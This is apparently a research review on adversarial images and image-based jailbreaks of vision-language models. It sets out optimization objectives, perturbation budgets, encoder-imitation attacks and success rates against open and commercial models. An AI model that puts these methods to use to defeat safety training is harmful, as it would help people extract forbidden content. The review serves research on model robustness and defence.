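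*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear explanation more directly. Many networks are exactly linear within each of many small regions of possible images. If the explanation held strictly, an image and its adversarial version would lie in the same region. They didn't, and moving in the fast gradient sign direction crossed more boundaries between regions than moving in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's fundamental assumption.

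That conclusion is right about exact linearity, but the linear explanation could still hold approximately, since a line made of many short pieces can be nearly straight. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that predictions from the gradient alone closely matched the damage they measured. The approximation seems to work for small changes and to get worse as the allowed change grows.

### One change for thousands of images

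All these attacks compute a new change for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found that a single change could fool a classifier on most images, including ones it had never seen. They looked for a perturbation v that stays within a limit ξ and changes the label k(x) for at least a chosen share of images:

$$\|v\|_p \le \xi, \qquad \Pr_{x}\big(k(x+v) \ne k(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

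Here δ is the share of images on which the perturbation may fail, not a change to the pixels. The method goes through the images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation fails on an image, the method adds the smallest extra change that would give that image a different label, then trims the total perturbation back to the limit.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed perturbations from 10,000 photographs in ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 labels, and tested them on 50,000 others. With no pixel value changing by more than 10 out of 255, a single perturbation applied to every image changed the label of 77.8% to 93.7% of the test images, depending on which of six networks they attacked. On one of those networks, a universal perturbation changed 85% of labels, compared with 10% for a random perturbation of equal overall size.

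A perturbation computed from only 500 photographs, fewer than one per label, fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the test images.

To find out why this works, they computed the shortest route to a different label for many images. The routes pointed in related directions, which allowed a single small perturbation to work on so many images. A small set of directions captured much of the pattern, and a random perturbation built from just 100 of them fooled the network on 38% of images, nearly four times the rate for an unrestricted random perturbation.

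However, the attacker had little control over which label the classifier gave. The perturbations pushed most images towards a few dominant labels that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues hadn't chosen. A reusable jailbreak needs a more specific effect, because it has to make the model comply with each request, not just change its answer.

### Patterns that people cannot see

The linear explanation shows how small changes add up, but not why a network gives weight to such fragile patterns in the first place. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the patterns are really useful for classification. A feature, in their sense, is any number computed from an image, such as a measure of how furry something looks. With two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature g is useful if it tends to agree with the right label:

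$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot g(x)\,\big] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it remains useful after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot g(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

The set Δ(x) contains the changes that an attacker may make to an image x. A non-robust feature helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can use one of these changes to make it indicate the wrong class. Classifiers can learn such features because training rewards accuracy, whether or not people can see the features used.

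In the main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random target label for each CIFAR-10 training image and altered the image slightly until a standard classifier gave it that label. They then stored the altered image under the new label, so a picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labeled "ship".

They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on ordinary, correctly labeled photographs. It classified 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally and 10% for random guessing. If the alterations had been meaningless noise, the network should have learned almost nothing about real photographs.

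One objection to the random-label result is that altering a picture towards "ship" might also add a trace of something visibly ship-like. Gabriel Goh showed that such traces could account for a small amount of the accuracy. But Ilyas and colleagues had also run a version in which the new label followed a fixed rule, so that every dog picture, for example, got the same wrong label. Learning from the visible content would then lead the network to the wrong answer, yet it still classified 43.7% of ordinary photographs correctly.

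They also tried the reverse, rebuilding the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used, then training a new network on them in the ordinary way. The new network classified 48.2% of images correctly under a mild attack, compared with 4.5% for a network trained on the original images. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs was lower, at 85.4%. Some of the vulnerability therefore comes from the data, not just from how developers train networks.

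Different networks may learn the same non-robust features from similar data, which could explain the transfer that Szegedy and colleagues had already observed. Non-robust features don't account for every adversarial example, though. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that Preetum Nakkiran had constructed some that don't use them, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as they seem. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone. The paper's position is that adversarial examples are not real features.

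The two explanations are compatible, since one is about how changes add up and the other is about what networks learn. Ilyas and colleagues thought linearity wasn't a sufficient explanation by itself, partly because less linear classifiers hadn't been more robust.

The cause is still an open question. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested classifiers on the same pictures at several resolutions. As resolution rose, adversarial examples became easier to make, and the extra distortion needed to reach a chosen label, already small, shrank further. This agrees with the worked example. But most proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable assume that real images occupy a much larger part of the space of possible images than the researchers found. They couldn't tell whether the trend comes from the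 geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

### Predictions for vision-language models

If these results carry over from classifiers, they suggest the following about models that take images and answer in text:

- **Optimized images should work within a small budget.** With white-box access, an attacker should be able to change a model's answer using alterations that are hard to see, when random noise of the same size has almost no effect.
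- **Attackers should be able to choose the answer.** Targeted attacks worked on classifiers from the start. No classifier experiment tested whether an image could produce a whole harmful answer from a model trained to refuse.
- **One image should work with many requests.** This is an extrapolation, because universal perturbations stayed the same while the pictures varied, whereas in a reusable jailbreak the image stays the same while the typed request varies.
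- **Some optimized images should transfer.** This should be most common between models that have learned similar features or share an encoder.
- **Weak attacks should make models look safer than they are.** A model that resists a one-step attack may still fail against one with many steps.
- **Sound should have the same weakness.** A few seconds of speech contain tens of thousands of samples, and Carlini and Wagner had already fooled a speech recognizer with small changes by 2018.

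Neither explanation predicts typographic attacks, in which visible text fools a model, because both are about changes that people barely notice. By 2021, researchers had found that a handwritten label could fool CLIP, an image encoder later used in vision-language models.

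## How does an optimized image jailbreak a vision-language model?

In June 2023, two groups used methods for fooling classifiers to make vision-language models write forbidden text. Both adjusted an image's pixels until a chosen text became likely, which requires access to the whole model. A month later, a third group showed that access to the encoder can be enough if the altered image imitates a picture of something harmful. These two types of attack correspond to the generator and encoder levels, respectively, in the survey by Xuannan Liu and colleagues.

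### Raising the probability of a chosen text

An attacker who wants a classifier to choose the label t minimizes the loss for that label, which is normally −log p(t | x), where p is the probability that the classifier gives to t. A language model also produces probabilities, one for each possible next word. The attacker can therefore choose a text made of the words y₁ to yₘ and add up the losses for all of them:

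$$\min_{x_{\text{adv}} \in \mathcal{B}} \; -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p\,(y_i \mid x_{\text{adv}},\, q,\, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Here q is the typed request and B is the set of images the attacker may use. If the text is a single word, the formula has the same form as the one for the classifier attack. Projected gradient descent also works, but the gradient has to run from the answer back through the language model, the connector and the encoder to the pixels.

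Suppose the target text has ten words, and the model, given an ordinary image, assigns each a probability of 0.1. The whole text then has a probability of one in ten billion, and the sum in the formula is about 23. If the attacker changes the pixels until each word has a probability of 0.9, the sum falls to about 1, and the model writes the whole text about 35% of the time.

Unlike someone attacking a classifier, who can target the exact label they want, a jailbreak attacker usually has no full answer to target, because someone who could write out the harmful answer wouldn't need the model. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, targeted only the opening of a harmful answer. Once a model had begun that way, it continued without further help. This resembles typing an instruction to begin with an agreeable phrase, except that the pixels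 make the opening likely.

In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) chose a less direct target. They optimized an image to make the model more likely to produce 66 insulting sentences, without including any request in the objective, and then gave the model that image with harmful requests. They compare this to prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a task by adjusting its input instead of its parameters. In their view, the sentences serve as examples of harmful behaviour, and the image moves the model into a "jailbroken mode". The label "obfuscation" in *From LLMs to MLLMs* doesn't fit that explanation.

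The other difference from attacks on classifiers is that the change can be visible. Research on classifiers usually kept changes small so that the picture still showed a dog and "bus" was plainly the wrong label. In a jailbreak, the answer is forbidden whatever the image looks like. The attacker is often the user, who has no reason to hide the image, so the set B can contain every possible image. A small perturbation budget still matters if the attacker has to get the image past another person, and it also lets researchers compare how easily models fail.

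### The first results

Qi and colleagues tested their images on MiniGPT-4, an early open vision-language model, using 40 harmful requests and collecting ten answers to each. They read the answers themselves and counted the harmful ones. For the attacks with a budget, they started from a photograph of a panda. They also computed a text to make the model produce the same 66 sentences. The text was as long as the image, measured in the units the language model reads.

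| Input added to the request | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Optimized image, ε = 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Optimized image, ε = 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Optimized image, ε = 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| Optimized image, no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
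| Optimized text, no limit | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The insulting sentences had nothing to do with disinformation or crime, yet the images made the model more willing to help with both. This supports the prediction, based on universal perturbations, that one image could work with many requests. *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (Niu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) later reported the same for requests and pictures not used in the optimization.

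MiniGPT-4 was an easy target, though, since it already complied with half of the requests about violence and crime when given an ordinary image. A version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-Chat, a language model with more thorough safety training, was a harder target. Qi and colleagues tested it for offensive language rather than help with crimes, using 1,225 text openings that tend to lead to offensive continuations. An automatic judge found 9.2% of its continuations toxic without an attack and 52.3% with the most effective of the optimized images.

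Carlini and colleagues reported a 100% success rate on LLaVA, LLaMA-Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4. They counted an attack as successful if a chosen toxic phrase appeared anywhere in the answer. Under the same criterion, a text attack succeeded when the model swore at the user and then said it was joking. The result is therefore better evidence that an attack can control a few words than that it can elicit useful help with a crime.

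The paper set no meaningful limit on how much an image could change, but it measured how far each successful image had moved from its starting point. This distance, calculated as the square root of the summed squared changes, averaged 0.86 for LLaVA and between 2.51 and 3.91 for the other models. The paper calls LLaVA ten times more vulnerable, although these distances differ by a factor of only three to five.

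In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) optimized for a target closer to the attacker's goal. They paired harmful requests with replies that agreed to help, and optimized one image to make those replies likely. They then tested the image on 100 other requests and judged the answers by hand. The model was again LLaVA with LLaMA-2-Chat, in a 13-billion-parameter version.

With an unaltered photograph, the model complied with 4% of the requests. With optimized images, it complied with 10% at a budget of 1/255, 8% at 2/255, 76% at 4/255 and 92% at 8/255. The jailbreak therefore worked at 4/255, half the budget that Mądry and colleagues had used to test classifiers on small photographs.

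With no limit on how much the image could change, the success rate fell to 64%. After examining the failures, Bailey and colleagues suspected that the optimization had overfitted to the target replies, so the model repeated the agreeable opening but didn't answer the request. Attacks on classifiers don't have this problem, because the attacker only wants the model to output the label t, and a lower loss makes that more likely.

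They also tested whether an image could make the model write one exact sentence, whatever the user asked. This worked 94% of the time with a budget of 4/255 and at least 99% of the time with larger budgets. A leading text attack worked only 13.5% of the time, and it often failed because the model wrote the sentence and then kept going. The results showed that an attacker could choose this model's whole answer, a possibility that earlier work on classifiers, which output only labels, had left open.

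### Imitating a harmful picture

The encoder construction leaves the answer out of the formula. In Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in pieces*, whose lead author also led the oldest of the surveys, the attacker picks a harmful picture and looks for another image with nearly the same vector:

$$\min_{x_{\text{adv}} \in \mathcal{B}} \; \big\| E(x_{\text{adv}}) - E(x_{\text{harm}}) \big\|_2$$

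E is the encoder and x_harm is the harmful picture. The formula in the survey by Xuannan Liu and colleagues uses the angle between the vectors instead of the distance, but the aim is the same. The target is a point in the encoder's space rather than a classifier's label. The attacker needs no gradients from the language model and can use the same image with different questions.

This attack also uses a vague, harmless typed question and leaves the image to supply the harmful subject. In the experiments by Qi and Bailey, the typed request is openly harmful and the image makes the model accept it. Here the language model receives vectors much like those of the harmful picture and answers the question about them. Since its safety training was mostly on text, it may not refuse.

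In principle, the optimized image can do little more than the harmful picture it imitates, but it looks ordinary, so it may get past a person or a filter that would stop the original. The formula doesn't attack the model's refusals directly, so the method depends on the model already answering questions about harmful pictures that it would refuse if the harmful content were written out.

Shayegani and colleagues tried four kinds of target: harmful words processed by the text encoder, a picture of those words, a picture of a harmful object, and a picture with both the words and the object. They made 6,400 attempts in all on LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2, covering eight areas, and three people judged the answers.

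| Target of the optimization | LLaVA | LLaMA-Adapter V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Picture of text | 84.9% | 60.4% |
| Picture of an object | 84.9% | 60.8% |
| Picture of text and object | 87.0% | 63.3% |

Text almost never worked as a target, even though the encoder, CLIP, was trained to place pictures near their descriptions. Its image and text vectors still occupy separate regions. Shayegani and colleagues suggest that an image pushed towards a text vector ends up far from where real pictures lie, so the language model can't interpret it. A picture of the same words avoids this problem because its vector is already in the image region.

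Shayegani and colleagues attribute the lower rates for LLaMA-Adapter V2 to its weaker understanding of images, so the rates don't show that the model was safer. A model that can't recognize the harmful object can't give harmful advice about it. This attack may therefore become more effective as models get better at understanding images, unless their safety training improves too.

### Why pixels are easier to attack than words

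Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can't make a token slightly more like another one. For a small change δ to an image, the loss changes by approximately

$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) \approx \nabla_x L(x)^\top \delta$$

One gradient calculation therefore shows which way to move every pixel value at once. An attacker can also compute a gradient for a text token's vector, but has to replace the whole token with another, whose vector may be far away. The gradient is a poor guide to the effect of such a large change, so text attacks use it to pick promising replacements and then test them, often hundreds per step.

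An image also lets the attacker give the language model inputs that no text can produce. The encoder and connector can output vectors that lie between those of real tokens, and some of these may cause a harmful answer even if no sequence of words does.

Carlini and colleagues found that the best existing text attack made Vicuna, the language model inside MiniGPT-4 and one version of LLaVA, produce the chosen toxic text in only 8% of attempts. To check whether Vicuna was resistant or the attack was weak, they tested attacks on an older model, GPT-2, using problems they had already solved by brute force. The best attack solved only 11.1% of these problems, and 30.6% when it could change ten times as many tokens. Because the attack often missed solutions that existed, its failures on Vicuna are little evidence that the model is safe.

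They conjectured that a better text attack would also break safety-trained models. Within weeks, Andy Zou and colleagues published one, called greedy coordinate gradient. In tests by Bailey and colleagues, it had an 82% success rate on LLaVA with LLaMA-2-Chat. The image attack did worse than that with a budget of 4/255 and better, at 92%, with a budget of 8/255. By the end of 2023, the gap between image and text attacks was fairly small for jailbreaks but still large when the attacker needed the model to produce an exact sentence.

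Several authors attribute the weakness to the size of the input. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), an early survey of how developers make language models behave as intended, attributes it to the high-dimensional visual input. Qi and colleagues calculate that an image of 224 by 224 pixels, which takes up 32 tokens in MiniGPT-4, can have about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁷ different sets of pixel values, while 32 words from a list of 10,000 allow only 10¹²⁸ texts.

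These numbers can't be the whole explanation, since nobody could try all 10¹²⁸ texts either. The number of pixels matters because many small changes add up, as in the arithmetic for linear classifiers, but the attacker also needs a gradient to find the right changes. Qi and colleagues' comparison suggests how much this helps. Their text attack took about 12 times as much computation as the image attack, yet it reduced the loss less than an image whose pixel changes were limited to 16/255. They added that better methods for searching text might narrow the difference.

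### Models that turn images into tokens

Chameleon, a model from Meta, turns images into tokens, which might seem to solve the problem of continuous input. Its encoder produces 1,024 vectors for an image, and the model replaces each with the closest entry in a fixed list, so image and text become sequences of the same kind. The replacement works like rounding. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the token the same and occasionally makes it jump to another, so an attacker has no useful gradient to follow.

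Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, got around this with a method from research on classifiers. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had shown that an attacker can substitute a smooth approximation for a step that blocks the gradient. Rando and colleagues trained a small network, which they call a tokenizer shortcut, to imitate the rounding, then computed gradients through the network.

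The attack has two versions, one that predicts the vector the language model would receive and one that predicts how likely each token in the list is. On 80 harmful requests, they succeeded 70.0% and 71.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% without an attack and 63.8% for greedy coordinate gradient, a text attack. The images took a little over a third of the text attack's computation.

However, Rando and colleagues got those rates with the shortcut still in the model. On the unmodified Chameleon, the first version dropped to 0% and the second to 47.5%. The text attack did better there, although the paper concludes that images outperform text. Rounding didn't stop the image attack, but it removed the advantage of images in this experiment.

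This protection depends on whether a model rounds image vectors to tokens, not on when its developer added vision. Qwen3.5, for example, was trained on images from the start but still passes them to its language model as continuous vectors.

### White-box attacks in 2025 and 2026

Qi and colleagues' attack works poorly on some newer models. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, repeated it on Qwen2-VL-7B with full access to the model. Of 315 harmful requests, the model complied with 18.4% without an attack and only 0.95%, or three requests, when given the optimized image. This is probably because an image optimized to produce insults steers the output away from the request, and the judge counted only answers that did what the request asked.

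Other white-box attacks on the same model had high success rates. One that optimizes an image and text together reached 97.8%. Cui and colleagues' own method reached 81.6% with an image also designed to work on other models. When they dropped the constraints meant for that purpose, the rate on Qwen2-VL-7B rose to 89.8%. The wording they added to the requests gave only 15.9% without the image, so it isn't responsible for the high rate.

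Their main change was to the objective. The sum of −log p rewards one exact wording, although many different answers would serve the attacker. Cui and colleagues instead reward an answer that comes close in meaning:

$$\min_{x_{\text{adv}}} \; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(\mu_t,\ \textstyle\sum_{j \ge t} w_{t,j}\, e_j\big)\Big)$$

T is the number of tokens in the target text, and e_j is the vector of its j-th token, with a little noise added. The vector μ_t is the average of the vectors of all tokens in the model's vocabulary, weighted by the probability the model gives each one at position t. The weights w are larger for the parts of the remaining target that best match what the model is about to write. With the image constraints in place, the older objective reached 72.4% on Qwen2-VL-7B and the new one reached 81.6%.

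The new objective addresses a problem Bailey and colleagues encountered, where an image made the model repeat the target's words without achieving the target's purpose. The old approach is still competitive on a second set of requests. The joint attack on image and text, which uses exact wording, reached 70.0% there, compared with 72.7% for the new method.

Attackers have also combined optimization with other techniques. *Pushing the Limits of Safety* (2025), a report on a competition in jailbreaking vision-language models, describes an attack in which one team paired optimized inputs with disguised requests. The attack succeeded on 91.6% of 350 harmful prompts for Qwen-VL and 98.9% for InternVL-2. In the team's breakdown, each technique succeeded less often alone, with optimization reaching 72.8% and disguise 64.6%.

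All these jailbreaks targeted open models from 2023 and 2024 with about 7 billion parameters. They show that white-box attackers could still jailbreak small models after several years of better safety training. They don't show whether the same attacks would work on the much larger open models of 2026, where computing each gradient takes far more computation.

An attacker could avoid much of that computation by targeting the encoder, which is usually a small part of the system. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack of this kind, which computes no gradients through the language model, and finds that current models are still vulnerable. The attack is meant to make models misread images, not to jailbreak them.

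Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that the encoder matters even when the attacker uses the whole model. When they attacked LLaVA-1.5 this way, most of the damage was already present in the vectors that the language model received. With the standard encoder, attacks aimed at a chosen caption succeeded close to 100% of the time at perturbation limits of both 4/255 and 8/255. Earlier encoders trained to resist such perturbations helped somewhat at 4/255, but most attacks succeeded again at 8/255. An encoder trained against adversarial examples on a much larger collection of images and captions suppressed the attacks. The likelihood construction and the encoder construction therefore seem to exploit much the same weakness, although only the likelihood construction includes the language model in its formula.

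## Do optimized images work on models the attacker cannot inspect?

White-box attacks need the model's gradients, which companies don't provide for private models. An attacker can instead optimize an image on an open model, called the surrogate, and hope that it also works on the target. Earlier research on classifiers showed that this often causes some error, but much less often produces the particular result an attacker wants.

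### What transferred between classifiers

An attacker can train the surrogate on the target's answers. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, had the target label a small set of inputs and trained their own network on the labels. They used this network to find new inputs that would reveal more about the target, had the target label those too, and repeated the process. Adversarial examples made on the finished network fooled a classifier hosted by MetaMind 84.24% of the time, one hosted by Amazon 96.19% of the time, and one hosted by Google 88.94% of the time.

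Any wrong label counted as a success in those tests. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) also tested whether a label chosen by the attacker would transfer. They used five ImageNet classifiers and 100 photographs that all five labeled correctly.

| Surrogate | Wrong label on a different model | Chosen label on a different model |
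|---|---|---|
| One model | 61–95% | 0–4% |
| Four models together | 94–100% | 11–46% |

These images were more heavily altered than most in this field, with typical changes of 17 to 31 of the 255 brightness steps.

Yanpei Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of the five models were nearly perpendicular, so the most damaging way to change an image differed between models. But the models' boundaries around the correct label lined up well. An image that one model no longer recognizes as a dog is therefore likely to fool the others, though they may disagree about what it shows.

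They also tested images on Clarifai, a commercial service whose model and training data they didn't know, to see if it would give each image a label they had chosen. With one surrogate, 57% of the images got labels unrelated to the true one, but only 2% got a label close to the chosen one. With four surrogates, the figures were 76% and 18%.

A jailbreak is closer to the chosen-label attack, so the classifier results suggest that an image optimized on one model should rarely jailbreak another, and that optimizing it on several surrogate models should help.

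### Making a model misdescribe an image

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, tried to make models describe a photograph as something else. They chose a false description for each photograph and generated a picture to match it. They then altered the photograph, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range, until a surrogate encoder such as CLIP produced similar vectors for the two images. They scored each target model's answer by its similarity to the false description, with higher scores meaning a closer match.

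| Target model | Unaltered photograph | Transfer alone | Transfer, then queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| LLaVA | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

Transfer alone worked well on UniDiffuser but had almost no effect on LLaVA or Img2Prompt. For the last column, Zhao and colleagues also sent the target many slightly different versions of the image and estimated a gradient from its answers. Much of the effect on LLaVA therefore came from querying the target repeatedly. Zhao and colleagues describe the success rate as surprisingly high, but a similarity score doesn't show how many answers matched the false description.

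Commercial models can misread such images too. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues tested Google's chatbot Bard in 2023 and altered its image descriptions 22% of the time, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025). The title of a 2025 paper by Zhaoyi Li and colleagues gives a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Cui and colleagues class both studies as attacks on image recognition and treat jailbreaks separately. But *MAA* (2025), which tested misdescription attacks on MiniGPT-4 and Llama 3.2, calls better attack performance on large models an open challenge.

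### Jailbreaks that seemed to transfer

Niu and colleagues reported in early 2024 that jailbreaks also transferred. They optimized images on three versions of MiniGPT-4 at once, using 25 harmful requests, and tested them on four other open models with 100 new requests. They counted an answer as a success if it was directly harmful, if it was partly about the request and partly about the image, or if it merely rephrased the request.

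| Target model | All successes | Direct harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 59% | 59% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 59% | 25% |
| InstructBLIP | 33% | 6% |
| LLaVA | 28% | 28% |

These figures come from combining two images made in separate runs. A single image reached 55% on mPLUG-Owl2, 41% on MiniGPT-v2, 24% on InstructBLIP and 25% on LLaVA. Results were slightly worse with only two surrogates, as expected from the work on classifiers.

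The study's main weakness is that it doesn't report how often the four models answered the same requests without the optimized image. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, point out that about 25% is roughly what their own models scored with no attack at all. They also sent LLaVA a request that Niu and colleagues had used to illustrate successful transfer to that model, this time without any image, and got nearly the same answer.

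Schaeffer and colleagues also criticize the scoring, which they say counted any answer that didn't begin with a stock refusal as a success, even nonsense. Niu and colleagues say irrelevant answers counted as failures, but they don't explain who or what sorted the answers. Either way, the 59% for mPLUG-Owl2 could be a real effect, but there is no baseline to compare it with.

### A test on more than 40 models

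Schaeffer and colleagues ran a much larger test on more than 40 open vision-language models, including 18 they built themselves, with different combinations of encoder, language model and training data. They optimized each image to make harmful, useful replies likely, and had Claude 3 Opus score how harmful and helpful the answers were.

Every image jailbroke the model it was made on, but no image made on a single model jailbroke a different one. This held whether or not the two models shared an encoder or a language model, and regardless of the language model's safety training, the starting image or the set of requests.

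Using more surrogates didn't help either. An image optimized on eight models at once jailbroke all eight, in about as many steps as it took to jailbreak one, but failed on every model outside the group. In the classifier results, by contrast, four surrogates were enough to make some chosen labels transfer.

They then tested transfer between four nearly identical models. All four started with the same encoder, language model and connector weights, and the only difference was that three received extra training data. An image optimized on the model without the extra data raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model it was made for. In another test, the image became less effective as the attacked model was trained for longer. After two more passes through the training data, the score was about 40%, not far above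 the 30% without an attack.

Schaeffer and colleagues found strong transfer only when they attacked eight close relatives of the target together. Even this failed on one target whose developers, unlike those of its relatives, had trained the connector alone before training the rest of the model. Schaeffer and colleagues take this as a sign that the way image vectors enter the language model strongly affects transfer.

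They also suggest that an image gives the optimizer too much freedom. Each image has roughly 10 to the power of 2 million possible sets of pixel values, so the optimizer can easily find one that works on eight models and no others. But images for classifiers also have an enormous number of possible values, and an image that fools one classifier often fools others. The freedom probably matters most when the attacker needs a specific result.

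Schaeffer and colleagues tested one general way of optimizing an image, on fairly small open models, and lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks. They don't claim that transferable jailbreaks are impossible.

### What later attacks achieved

Cui and colleagues' 2026 image attack does transfer between open models. They made one image on Qwen2-VL-7B, using the objective that rewards meaning instead of exact wording. They also required the image to keep working when moved, rotated or resized, and penalized abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The judge was a version of Llama 2 trained to recognize harmful answers and instructed to reject answers that were vague or only discussed the request.

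The attack adds both text and an image to the request, so a fair test has to separate their effects. Cui and colleagues report the figures needed for this for four of their five open target models. The success rates below are for AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Target model | No attack | Added wording only | Wording and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
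| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |

On LLaVA-1.6, the added words accounted for nearly all of the attack's success. The image made a large difference on the other three models. Two of those come from the same Qwen family as the surrogate, but the third, GLM-4.1V, does not, so the image's effect isn't limited to models closely related to the surrogate.

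The same experiments support the earlier negative result. On AdvBench, the optimized image from Qi and colleagues averaged a 5.6% success rate across the five open targets, slightly below the 6.0% without an attack. A method that optimizes image and text together averaged 5.2%, despite its high success rate on the surrogate model.

Both of Cui and colleagues' changes seem necessary. On Qwen2.5-VL, the attack's success rate fell from 35.8% to 2.3% without the restrictions on the image, and to 2.9% when they went back to rewarding exact wording. The restrictions also produced patterns that look somewhat like letters. Cui and colleagues argue that such patterns transfer because many models learn to read text in images. If so, the image may work partly through features that different models recognize, which would make it less like the invisible noise that fools classifiers.

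Commercial models were harder to jailbreak. On three small models, the attack raised the rate from 26% to 39% (GPT-4.1-nano), from 28% to 42% (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) and from 6% to 16% (Claude 3 Haiku). On GPT-5, the rate rose only from 24% to 26%, and on Claude Sonnet 4.5 it fell from 30% to 20%. The figures for these last two models are all multiples of 2%, which suggests a test of about 50 requests, so the increase on GPT-5 may be a single answer. The researchers also left out the most harmful requests.

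Size may be part of the reason. Cui and colleagues found that transfer among Qwen models generally improved with a larger surrogate and got worse with a larger target. They expect larger surrogates to make the attack work on larger models, but they lacked the computing power to test this at the scale of GPT-5.

### Why the results differ

Attacks that make a model misread an image may transfer more easily than attacks that make it comply with a request, because they only have to change the encoder's output. To get compliance, an attacker also has to change how a particular language model responds to that output. This explanation fits the high success rates for misreading attacks on commercial models and the low rates for jailbreaks on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

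But the evidence is indirect, because Zhao and colleagues tested only misreading, while Schaeffer's and Cui's groups tested only jailbreaks, on different models and with different measures. The weak result on LLaVA also shows that even a chosen misreading doesn't always transfer.

Sharing an encoder between the surrogate and the target seems to help some attacks transfer but not others. It didn't help in Schaeffer's experiments, where the attacker optimized for the language model's answer. In Niu and colleagues' experiments, InstructBLIP gave the fewest direct harmful answers of the four targets, even though it has the same encoder as the MiniGPT-4 surrogates.

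But the jailbreak by Shayegani and colleagues worked on both LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter V2, which use the same CLIP encoder. The attack relies on the encoder giving the attacker's image a vector similar to that of a harmful picture, so it can transfer between models that share an encoder. The attacker still has to know which encoder the target uses.

Differences between judges explain some of the disagreement. If only direct harmful answers count, the rate that Niu and colleagues reported for InstructBLIP drops from 33% to 6%. Other studies measure toxicity instead of compliance, but a model can write something offensive without helping with a harmful request. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026) reports that images made on MiniGPT-4 led to toxic output from InstructBLIP 64.18% of the time.

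The judge is less likely to explain the success of Cui and colleagues. They also scored answers with StrongREJECT, which rates how specific and convincing an answer is from 0 to 1. The average score rose from 0.02 to 0.27 on Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.02 to 0.19 on GLM-4.1V. Their two changes to the method are a better explanation, since transfer to Qwen2.5-VL nearly disappeared when they removed either one.

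### How the surveys report transfer

The surveys by Xin Liu and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues came out before the negative result, and Schaeffer and colleagues cite both. The survey by Jiang and colleagues came out afterwards, in 2025, but its section on image jailbreaks doesn't mention the result. It states without qualification that the jailbreaks by Niu and colleagues transfer to MiniGPT-v2 and to LLaVA, the model for which the objections of Schaeffer and colleagues are strongest.

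Jiang and colleagues also misdescribe the method. They attribute the jailbreaks to contradictions between images and text, but Niu and colleagues optimized an image to make an agreeable reply likely. A developer who relied on the survey might look for mismatched images and text, which wouldn't address the attack.

The survey also doesn't consistently distinguish adversarial attacks from jailbreaks. It classifies the image hijacks of Bailey and colleagues as adversarial attacks, although some of them are jailbreaks. *JailbreakZoo* makes the opposite mistake by treating Zhao's study of adversarial attacks as a study of jailbreaks, so readers could take the study's evidence about misreading as evidence that jailbreaks transfer.

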